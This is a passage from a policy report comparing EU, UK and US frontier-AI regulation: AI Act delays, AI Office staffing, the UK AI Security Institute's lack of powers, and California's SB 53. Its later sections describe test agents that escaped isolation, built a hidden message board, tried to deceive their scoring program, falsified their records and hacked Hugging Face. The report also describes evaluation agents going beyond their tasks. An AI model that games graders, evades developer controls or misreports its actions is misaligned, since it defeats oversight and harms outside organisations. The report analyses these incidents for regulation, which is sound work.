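| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give two main reasons for postponing the original date. Standards and alternative guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. Keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs in a way the recitals call unjustified.

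The recitals don't explain why the standards were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for them in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They were probably late because the work was much harder than the timetable allowed for. The drafters had to turn words such as "appropriate" into requirements an assessor can check, for both recruitment software and insulin pumps. The aviation committee has spent seven years on a standard for one kind of machine learning in one industry, so two years for nearly everything else wasn't very realistic.

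Some of the other changes lighten the rules. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. Small firms get simpler paperwork, and the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring products after sale. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. These bans have been in force since 2 December 2026.

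### Whether the rules for models came first by choice

The rules on catastrophic risk came into force before the rules for high-risk systems. How deliberate this was depends on whether one counts from when the duties began or from when they became enforceable. In 2024 the legislators deliberately scheduled the model duties to begin a year before those for listed fields and two years before those for products. But for the first year the AI Office couldn't fine anybody for breaking the model duties. Its enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the duties for listed fields. On the original plan, a recruitment firm and a frontier developer would therefore have faced enforceable duties at the same time. The Omnibus put the developer's enforceable duties 16 months ahead of the recruitment firm's, and extended the lead over regulated products from one year to two.

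The longer gap looks like a by-product of delay. In the recitals, the legislators justify it by citing missing standards and authorities, and don't compare how serious the risks are. The model duties needed neither, because they had a code of practice and a single enforcer in Brussels, with only a few large developers to supervise. They were also quicker to set up because they require no certificate or outside assessor. The dates therefore don't show that the legislators thought catastrophe mattered more than faulty products, although they could have postponed both sets of duties and chose not to.

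The delay also matters less for some products than the table suggests. Stroke software must pass an assessment under medical device law whether or not the AI Act applies, but recruitment software has no certification regime outside the Act.

### Staff at the AI Office

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, which works on the most advanced models. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a member of parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

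Politis reported that by August the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people, so perhaps 30 work on compliance. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027. About half of the office's staff work in other units. The Commission lists six units in total, including one for "Excellence in AI and Robotics".

National authorities and notified bodies do most of the work on high-risk systems, so the EU has more than 30 people working on products. These bodies were among the parts of the system that weren't ready in time. The safety unit, which has 40 people working on catastrophic risk, is less than a tenth the size of NHTSA, but it has only a handful of companies to watch. Whether 40 people are enough depends mostly on whether they can understand a frontier model as well as the people who built it.

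Recruiting such people has been difficult. In 2025 the office had still not hired a head for the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had attracted some strong researchers, including one from Google and one from Britain's AI Security Institute. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since become chief scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office.

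The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to do. The office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of those systems is high-risk and needs outside assessment, the office has to arrange it. Regulated products such as medical devices stay with national authorities. Under the new law, the office is supposed to get "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed. The same experts may now have to divide their time between chatbots that screen job applicants and models that can break into networks.

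### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious use of the new powers may concern incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Among other things, it wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the EU.

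A fine is far from certain, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's scope in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

The exemption makes sense for experiments that can't harm anyone outside the laboratory, but an agent with internet access could. The danger may be greatest during testing, before the developer knows what the model can do. The Act is stricter about tests of high-risk products. A company testing an unfinished medical device in a hospital needs a testing plan and has to meet conditions that protect the people involved. If the lawyers are right, a developer testing a far more capable system needs no such plan, and the Commission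 could fix that only by asking for a change in the law.

### When a law should target the technology

Most laws regulate what people do, whatever tools they use. Fraud is illegal by letter, telephone or chatbot. The compute threshold instead brings a model under the law before anyone has used it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rules let regulators measure computing power easily, apply the same threshold to every company and act before harm occurs, without burdening small developers.

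The drawback is that companies can change the technology without removing the danger. When the EU regulated crops altered by recombinant DNA, some seed producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead, and obtained similar crops outside the rules. Developers could likewise train dangerous models with less computing power, while a harmless climate model might exceed a computing threshold. The AI Act limits the second problem by applying its threshold only to general-purpose models. For the first, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or amend the threshold itself, but it must first recognize the need to do so.

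Wang and colleagues therefore set three conditions for such rules: neutral rules must be impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must exceed the harms. They say nuclear power meets the first condition because a meltdown is too severe and irreversible to deal with afterwards. Their example for the second is AI-generated intimate imagery of real people, a well-documented harm that could justify mandatory filters in image generators. The new European ban comes close to requiring such filters, since it covers systems that foreseeably produce these images and lack reasonable safeguards, as well as those built for the purpose.

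The stroke program probably fails the test. Device law already requires its maker to show that it is safe and works as claimed, whatever technique it uses, so a neutral rule is practical. The risk meets the second condition well enough. A missed stroke can kill, and a network trained on one brand of scanner may fail on another for reasons specific to machine learning. But legislators could add a question about training data to device law, so a separate layer of AI rules would add little benefit for its cost. Wang and colleagues designed their conditions for technical proxies such as computing power, so applying them to a medical device goes slightly beyond their purpose. The result still favours Parliament's plan to put the AI requirements into device law.

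The case for regulating a frontier model that can break into computer networks without help is much stronger. Hacking with AI is already a crime, but the culprit may be anonymous or abroad, and in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic no person had ordered the attacks. Punishing misuse afterwards is a poor substitute for safeguards on the model. The risk is plausible because criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and it is attributable to the model when the attacker could not have succeeded without it. The duties to test, mitigate and report fall on a few companies that can afford them. The main drawback for everyone else is that safeguards may also block people looking for flaws in their own systems. The benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks if the safeguards work.

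The first condition is harder to meet for biological weapons. Governments can screen orders for dangerous materials and license laboratories. Wang and colleagues think these physical barriers would probably still work even if models supplied the missing knowledge. They also say the barriers could fail, for instance if AI found a way to make a weapon from readily available ingredients. A cautious government would want controls on models as well as these physical controls. A strict reader of the first condition could reply that the government should tighten the controls on materials first and see what risk remains.

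### Duplication and delay

The medical device industry's main complaint about the Act is duplication. MedTech Europe favoured Parliament's proposal for a single route to compliance through device law. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, replied that there is only one assessment anyway. Moving devices to Section B would have transferred the AI requirements into device law, so makers would still have had to meet them. Team-NB's members earn fees from these assessments, but the text of the Act supports them on this point. The Act also lets a maker include the AI requirements in its existing quality and risk management systems.

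Team-NB is less reassuring about the bodies that assess devices, which it expects may need a new designation under the AI Act. Those already approved under device law can assess AI for now if they meet certain conditions, but they have to apply by 28 January 2028. If few of them have enough staff who understand machine learning, device makers will have to wait however well the two laws fit together. This possible staff shortage seems a stronger objection than the paperwork. Switching to device law has drawbacks too. An observer quoted by Medical Device Network welcomed the idea but still expected a "disorderly transition".

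Civil-society groups object to the delay because it leaves people without protection the EU had promised. Suppose in early 2027 a company's software rejects a woman's job application because its training data contained few women in that role. Discrimination law already forbids this, but she has to suspect it and find evidence. Without the delay, the AI Act would have required the software's maker to check for such bias before selling the product and to keep records that an authority could inspect.

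The best argument for the postponement is that the duties would have had little effect in August 2026. Companies trying to comply would have had to guess what the law required, because they had no standards to follow, and there would have been no authorities to catch violators. That justifies postponing the duties, but it doesn't justify a related exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive. These systems can stay on the market without meeting the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same model. A vendor could therefore launch its recruitment software in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the duties, and it would have a reason to avoid improvements big enough to count as significant changes.

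The legislators set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but none for those used by private employers. As a result, someone applying for a job at a private company may not get the protection that an applicant to the town hall will eventually have under the Act.

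## Britain: sector regulators and the AI Security Institute

Britain has no general AI law and divides the work between institutions, whereas the European Union covers products and general-purpose models in one law. Existing British regulators deal with uses of AI in their own sectors, and the AI Security Institute, a government research body, studies the most capable models.

### From the white paper to the institute

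Britain addressed sector regulation first. The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) set out five principles for existing regulators to apply to AI in every sector: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. For example, a medical regulator would work out how the safety principle applies to diagnostic software, and a financial regulator would work out how the fairness principle applies to a program that decides on loans.

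The government reasoned in its white paper that risk depends on use. A chatbot that summarises a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. The government therefore planned no new regulator. It also gave the principles no legal force at first, because it thought early legislation would burden businesses. It expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, unless monitoring showed that the principles were working without a law. Like the regulation of uses that Wang and colleagues later argued for, this approach left no sector regulator responsible for a model that is dangerous before anyone builds a product on it.

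The AI Security Institute developed almost separately from the system of sector regulators. In April 2023 the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on general-purpose models, soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. The same month, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed the AI Security Institute.

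In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They wanted it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This sharpened the division of work between the institute and regulators, clearly leaving problems such as biased recruitment software to the regulators. But Britain has no recruitment regulator. Its data protection and equality bodies each cover part of the problem, and neither approves software before employers use it.

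### What each side can do

British sector regulators can often keep a product off the market, fine its maker or order a recall. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, noted in its briefing *Mission critical* (2023) that some regulators can demand information and set conditions before release, while others have much narrower powers. Many also have trouble regulating the developer of a model that other companies build into their products.

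The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a recent example of strong sector powers. The transport secretary must authorise a car before it may drive itself on British roads. The car must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, almost the same phrase as in the UN rules. A named company must take responsibility for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the company is responsible, and the law protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution. The government can fine the company, order it to fix the fault, or suspend the authorisation. Most of this needs further regulations, and ministers planned to finish the system in the second half of 2027, but they brought forward small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026.

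The AI Security Institute has no comparable powers. It says it tests leading systems before public release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and carries out and funds research on making AI safer. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, said the institute has more than 100 technical specialists and argued that the government couldn't rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on 2 December that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

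Suppose that the institute tests a new model and concludes that its safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, and the developer disagrees. The institute can explain its findings to the company, brief ministers and publish. It can't delay the release by a day. In October Narayan told developers that if they could not control a system's risks, they should "not release the system", but this was a request. (The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer for breaking its duties or restrict a model's access to the market.)

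The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, examined this arrangement in November. According to its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn about incidents, or that action will follow when the company's safety assessment differs from the public one. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no power to halt deployment and no independent checks on developers' safety claims.

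The AI Security Institute's lack of enforcement powers has an advantage, since engineers may speak more freely to a fellow researcher than to an official who could fine their employer. The institute seems to want to keep that role. Its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes its aim as contributing expertise to industry standards, without seeking to mandate requirements. But developers can refuse access, and they have most reason to do so when they expect bad results.

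Testing also creates risks. In August the institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they used it to go beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of the work. A government that wants its own evidence about dangerous models has to be able to contain them, which takes security engineers as well as AI researchers.

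### Comparing the money

In February 2024 the UK government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. In its response to the white paper consultation that month, it credited its "agile, sector-based approach" with letting regulators create measures for their own parts of the economy. The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million, ten times as much, so Britain appears to have favoured frontier models over sectors in its funding.

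That ratio is misleading. The £10 million was a supplement for organisations that already had budgets and staff, while the £100 million had to create an organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute collected approximate figures for seven regulators in 2022:

| Regulator | Yearly revenue or spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | £154 million | 1,102 |
| Ofgem (gas and electricity) | £142 million | 1,187 |
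| Civil Aviation Authority | £140 million | 1,270 |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | £120 million | 1,177 |
| Food Standards Agency | £100 million | 2,945 |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | £90 million | 671 |
| Office of Rail and Road | £36 million | 336 |

Together, the seven regulators have budgets of about £782 million a year and 8,700 staff. The taskforce's £100 million was a single sum for 18 months, or about £67 million a year. To match it, the regulators would have had to spend about 8.5% of their budgets on AI. They probably spent far less, because most of their staff do work that has little to do with AI, such as inspecting meat, railways and reactors.

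The £10 million was small even as a supplement. If these seven regulators had shared it equally, each would have received about £1.4 million, enough to employ 14 specialists for one year at £100,000 each. A regulator can't build a permanent team on a single payment of that size unless it moves money from its other work.

Their funding and spending differ too. Industry fees pay for much of the regulators' work, while the institute depends on taxpayers. The institute has given more than £15 million in research grants. It also supports The Alignment Project, an international fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Other governments, companies and charities contribute to that fund, so not all of that money came from the institute's budget.

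By 2025 the institute was receiving about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million but did not say over what period it would be spent (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The new money would add £40 million a year to the 2025 figure if spread over three years, or nearly triple the budget if spent in one.

The same announcement included £165 million for defences against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber programmes. None of this security funding pays for AI specialists at sector regulators. Regulators now pay for any such specialists mostly from their ordinary budgets, so there is no 2026 total to compare with the institute's. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a larger figure of £500 million from the Budget, but this covers AI-powered cyber defence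 and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier models.

New funding has therefore gone mainly to work on the most capable models, while the sector regulators still have far more staff and nearly all the legal powers. Whether this balance is sensible depends on how much of their existing capacity the regulators can turn to AI.

### The criticism of the Bletchley summit

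In October 2023, shortly before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the summit's agenda was too narrow. It said the government was concentrating on technical ways to avoid "hypothetical 'extreme risks'" from misuse or loss of control, while people were already suffering from discrimination and from systems that failed. It added that many risks come from how a particular system works in a particular setting, and that testing the underlying model would not reveal them.

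The briefing also argued that governments already knew how to handle much of this. Drug makers must provide evidence of safety and benefit before selling a medicine. Banks must check who their customers are to make money laundering harder, and operators of nuclear sites must limit their workers' exposure to radiation. None of the sectors it examined relied on voluntary standards alone, and it found no reason to treat AI differently. It warned against repeating the history of climate policy, in which governments kept studying a known danger and put off regulating it.

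One reply is that no sector regulator in 2023 was equipped to test a frontier model. The medicines agency could check whether a diagnostic program found tumours, but it had no team to test whether a chatbot could help somebody make a pathogen. Rules modelled on banking would not have helped either until somebody knew which customer requests were dangerous. The briefing itself partly supports this reply. It observed that the government depended largely on industry for its understanding of AI, and it welcomed the decision to invest in improving that understanding.

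This is a good argument for creating the institute, but it doesn't excuse slow progress on harms that regulators already understood. It also doesn't answer the point about legal powers, which looks stronger now than it did in 2023. The briefing asked for powers to obtain information from developers, independent audits before deployment and clearer liability. The MPs' ten gaps three years later include all of these in some form. Parliament has passed an Act on driverless cars, which were hardly the focus of the summit, but none on frontier models, which were its main subject. Political attention brought the institute money and expertise much faster than it produced enforceable rules.

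The briefing used the budget figures to argue that governing AI would need resources on the scale of the established regulators, and that the taskforce's one-off £100 million fell short.

### No frontier AI bill

Labour promised before the 2024 election to bring in binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. By early December 2026 its government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. A spokesperson conceded in September that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

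Ministers now want to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree common safeguards before passing a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

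The worry that regulation would drive developers out of Britain is reasonable, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and Britain is a much smaller market than the European Union. A developer that would tolerate European rules to reach 450 million people might not do the same for Britain's 70 million. But the risk depends on what the law requires. Few companies would leave over a duty to report serious incidents, particularly if they already had to report them elsewhere. A power to block releases would give them a stronger reason to leave.

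The government may gain some powers over developers without a separate AI law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November, would tighten security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies. The Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would consider using the bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Later in October, Smith wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that the government had proposed a new clause giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

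Such a clause could give the government a right to the access that developers now grant voluntarily. That would be a substantial change, and it is somewhat at odds with Reynolds's view that one country can't legislate alone. The Cabinet Office says the changes it is considering would protect essential services. They are well suited to a model that can break into a hospital's network, but it is less clear that they would cover one that can help somebody make a pathogen.

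## US state laws on frontier developers and the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Like Britain, the United States has no national law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a state law. These laws address catastrophic risk and leave products to other regulators. The first serious test of such a law came in July 2026, when only California's was in force. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

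### What counts as a catastrophe

California's law, SB 53, applies to "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

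- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage, and neither does harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

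The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across separate cases. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice to thousands of people with heart disease over a year, and 60 of them die. The total is above 50, but these are 60 separate incidents, and the chatbot did none of the things on the list. SB 53 leaves such deaths to whoever, if anyone, regulates medical software.

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters reaches that figure at about 17 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This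 limit spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up with rich investors and no customers could train an equally capable model and escape most of the law.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. The two laws differ mainly in how they handle reports and penalties:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
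|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

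New York also bars a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. This requirement is closer to a registration than a licence, because the statement covers the company's ownership and contact details. Charging developers at least gives the office funding that doesn't compete with other regulators' budgets.

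Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* concludes that the three laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations, and together bring American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act. The American laws require similar paperwork to the AI Act but rely on disclosure and fines, while the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market.

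### Disclosure without a standard to pass

A large frontier developer in California must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In it, the company must explain how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

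None of these requirements sets a level of safety that a model has to reach. One developer could promise to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, while another could promise to withhold a model only if it can design a new pathogen unaided. Both would comply, because both would have published a threshold. Unlike an American carmaker, a frontier developer in California writes the standard by which it judges itself, and the official who receives its documents has no power to reject a model as unsafe.

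The framework still has some legal force, because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger, according to Fortune (2026). If a company's framework promises a pause in that situation, continuing the work now violates California law. But this gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is hard to break. A company may also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

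ARI, an American advocacy group, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general to detect violations. SB 53 supports whistleblowing by barring retaliation against employees who work on catastrophic risks. It does not provide for routine inspections, a gap that Illinois's audits could fill. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a test its framework required. But without an outside safety standard, a clean audit would mostly show that the company had followed its own framework.

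The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the full law, whereas the maximum fine in Europe is at least 3% of revenue.

### What happened in July

The best outside account of the break-in is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the third is from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They read messages the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

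On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking skills. Each was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents. Some tasks were impossible because the designers had unintentionally included software flaws that could not be exploited in the required way. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

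The agents put most of their effort into deceiving the program that would score their answers. The attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and involved about 700 agents, grew out of that effort. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, although early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. They also found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents falsified parts of their own records, and about 7% of the records examined contained falsifications, all of them small.

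The damage was modest. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other models, datasets or applications that customers use. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI set limits on the investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and could describe only events between 26 June and 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, or the changes it planned. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators stated that they had disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. They praised the company's openness, and few companies would have allowed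 as much. But their remit did not cover what OpenAI knew beforehand or whether it should have stopped the tests. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

### Who could have intervened beforehand

No certifier had a reason to look at the test, because nobody had applied for approval and the agents had no intended use beyond the test itself. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype "not intended for release". Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part, but OpenAI was testing it on its own computers and wasn't supplying it to a customer.

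California came closest to having authority over the test. SB 53 already required OpenAI to have a framework covering internal use and to send summaries of its assessments to the state. If those summaries had mentioned earlier escapes, an official might have asked questions, but couldn't have ordered the company to postpone the test or strengthen its isolation. Prosecutors and courts had no role until somebody broke the law. In Europe, lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers this kind of testing.

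OpenAI was also running the kind of test that governments want developers to run. A developer can't find out whether a model can hack without giving it something to hack. For this test, OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. A law that only required more testing before release would have led to more experiments like this one. Britain's AI Security Institute, which faces no commercial pressure, had a similar but smaller problem in its own cyber tests.

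### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and lists four types. Theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Loss of control counts only on the same condition. Another type is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which the break-in was far too small to be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, therefore concentrate on the one type that requires no injury. It has several conditions, and an incident has to meet all of them:

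1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when little was public, and were unsure even whether the agents had been deceptive, since the agents might simply have used every available means of solving their tasks. The METR investigation has greatly reduced that doubt. Agents that falsify records to mislead a scoring program are deceiving somebody, though a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a scoring program isn't a control or a monitor. It also seems fairly clear that the evaluation was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

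The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with little financial loss and no injuries far from the mass casualties in the statute. The opposite reading is at least arguable, because a cyberattack without human oversight is one of the statute's listed routes to catastrophe, and several hundred agents had just organised one without instructions. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether that "demonstrates" an increased risk of a billion dollars in damage or only suggests it.

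California officials decided that the duty did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The hearing took place 16 days before METR published its findings on deception. Snow's office later added that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

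An earlier version of the bill set a lower threshold for reporting. A California State Assembly analysis lists, among the amendments, "reducing the scope" of some reportable incidents to those that cause harm. This change lightens the reporting duty but excludes most near misses, which aviation regulators collect because they reveal weaknesses without anyone being hurt. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its law defines a critical safety incident in the same words.

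Even a compulsory report would have had to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena would rather developers reported anything that reveals unexpected capabilities or security failures, whether or not it caused harm, and would give officials power to investigate. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for most incidents and fast ones only for emergencies. They also warn that companies have a reason to carry out fewer risk assessments if a duty applies only when they do one and no law sets a minimum. Their approach seems right for such a light duty, although a rule based on what is "unexpected" would need examples to be workable.

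Governor Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated". The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "critical safety incident" isn't among them, so changing it is up to the legislature.

Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the July incident. He may be right, and an auditor might have asked about the irregular activity in May, but an annual audit might not have come at the right time. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according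 to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights shared by a whole community. Both long predate frontier models and neither depends on SB 53's reporting duty. SB 53 expressly leaves other laws in place. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, Bonta could also argue that OpenAI had broken another statute, possibly SB 53 itself, which bans misleading statements.

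Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed 27 cases. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and new safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar escapes, so OpenAI's objection to being singled out is fair, but it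 doesn't answer the charge of misleading the public.

The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The other remedies matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants a court to order changes in how it develops and tests models.

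Such orders could amount to a set of safety rules for only one company, written by a judge with help from the experts each side calls. That is an awkward way to regulate an industry, but it could give California something that SB 53 doesn't provide.

Other states are relying on older laws too. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, three legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. The three included Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote California's and New York's laws and evidently didn't think them sufficient.

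### The argument that some severe risks have no sectoral owner

The break-in is the best available example for an argument against leaving AI entirely to sector regulators. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A sector regulator can act only where there is a product, a use or a licensed activity in its field.
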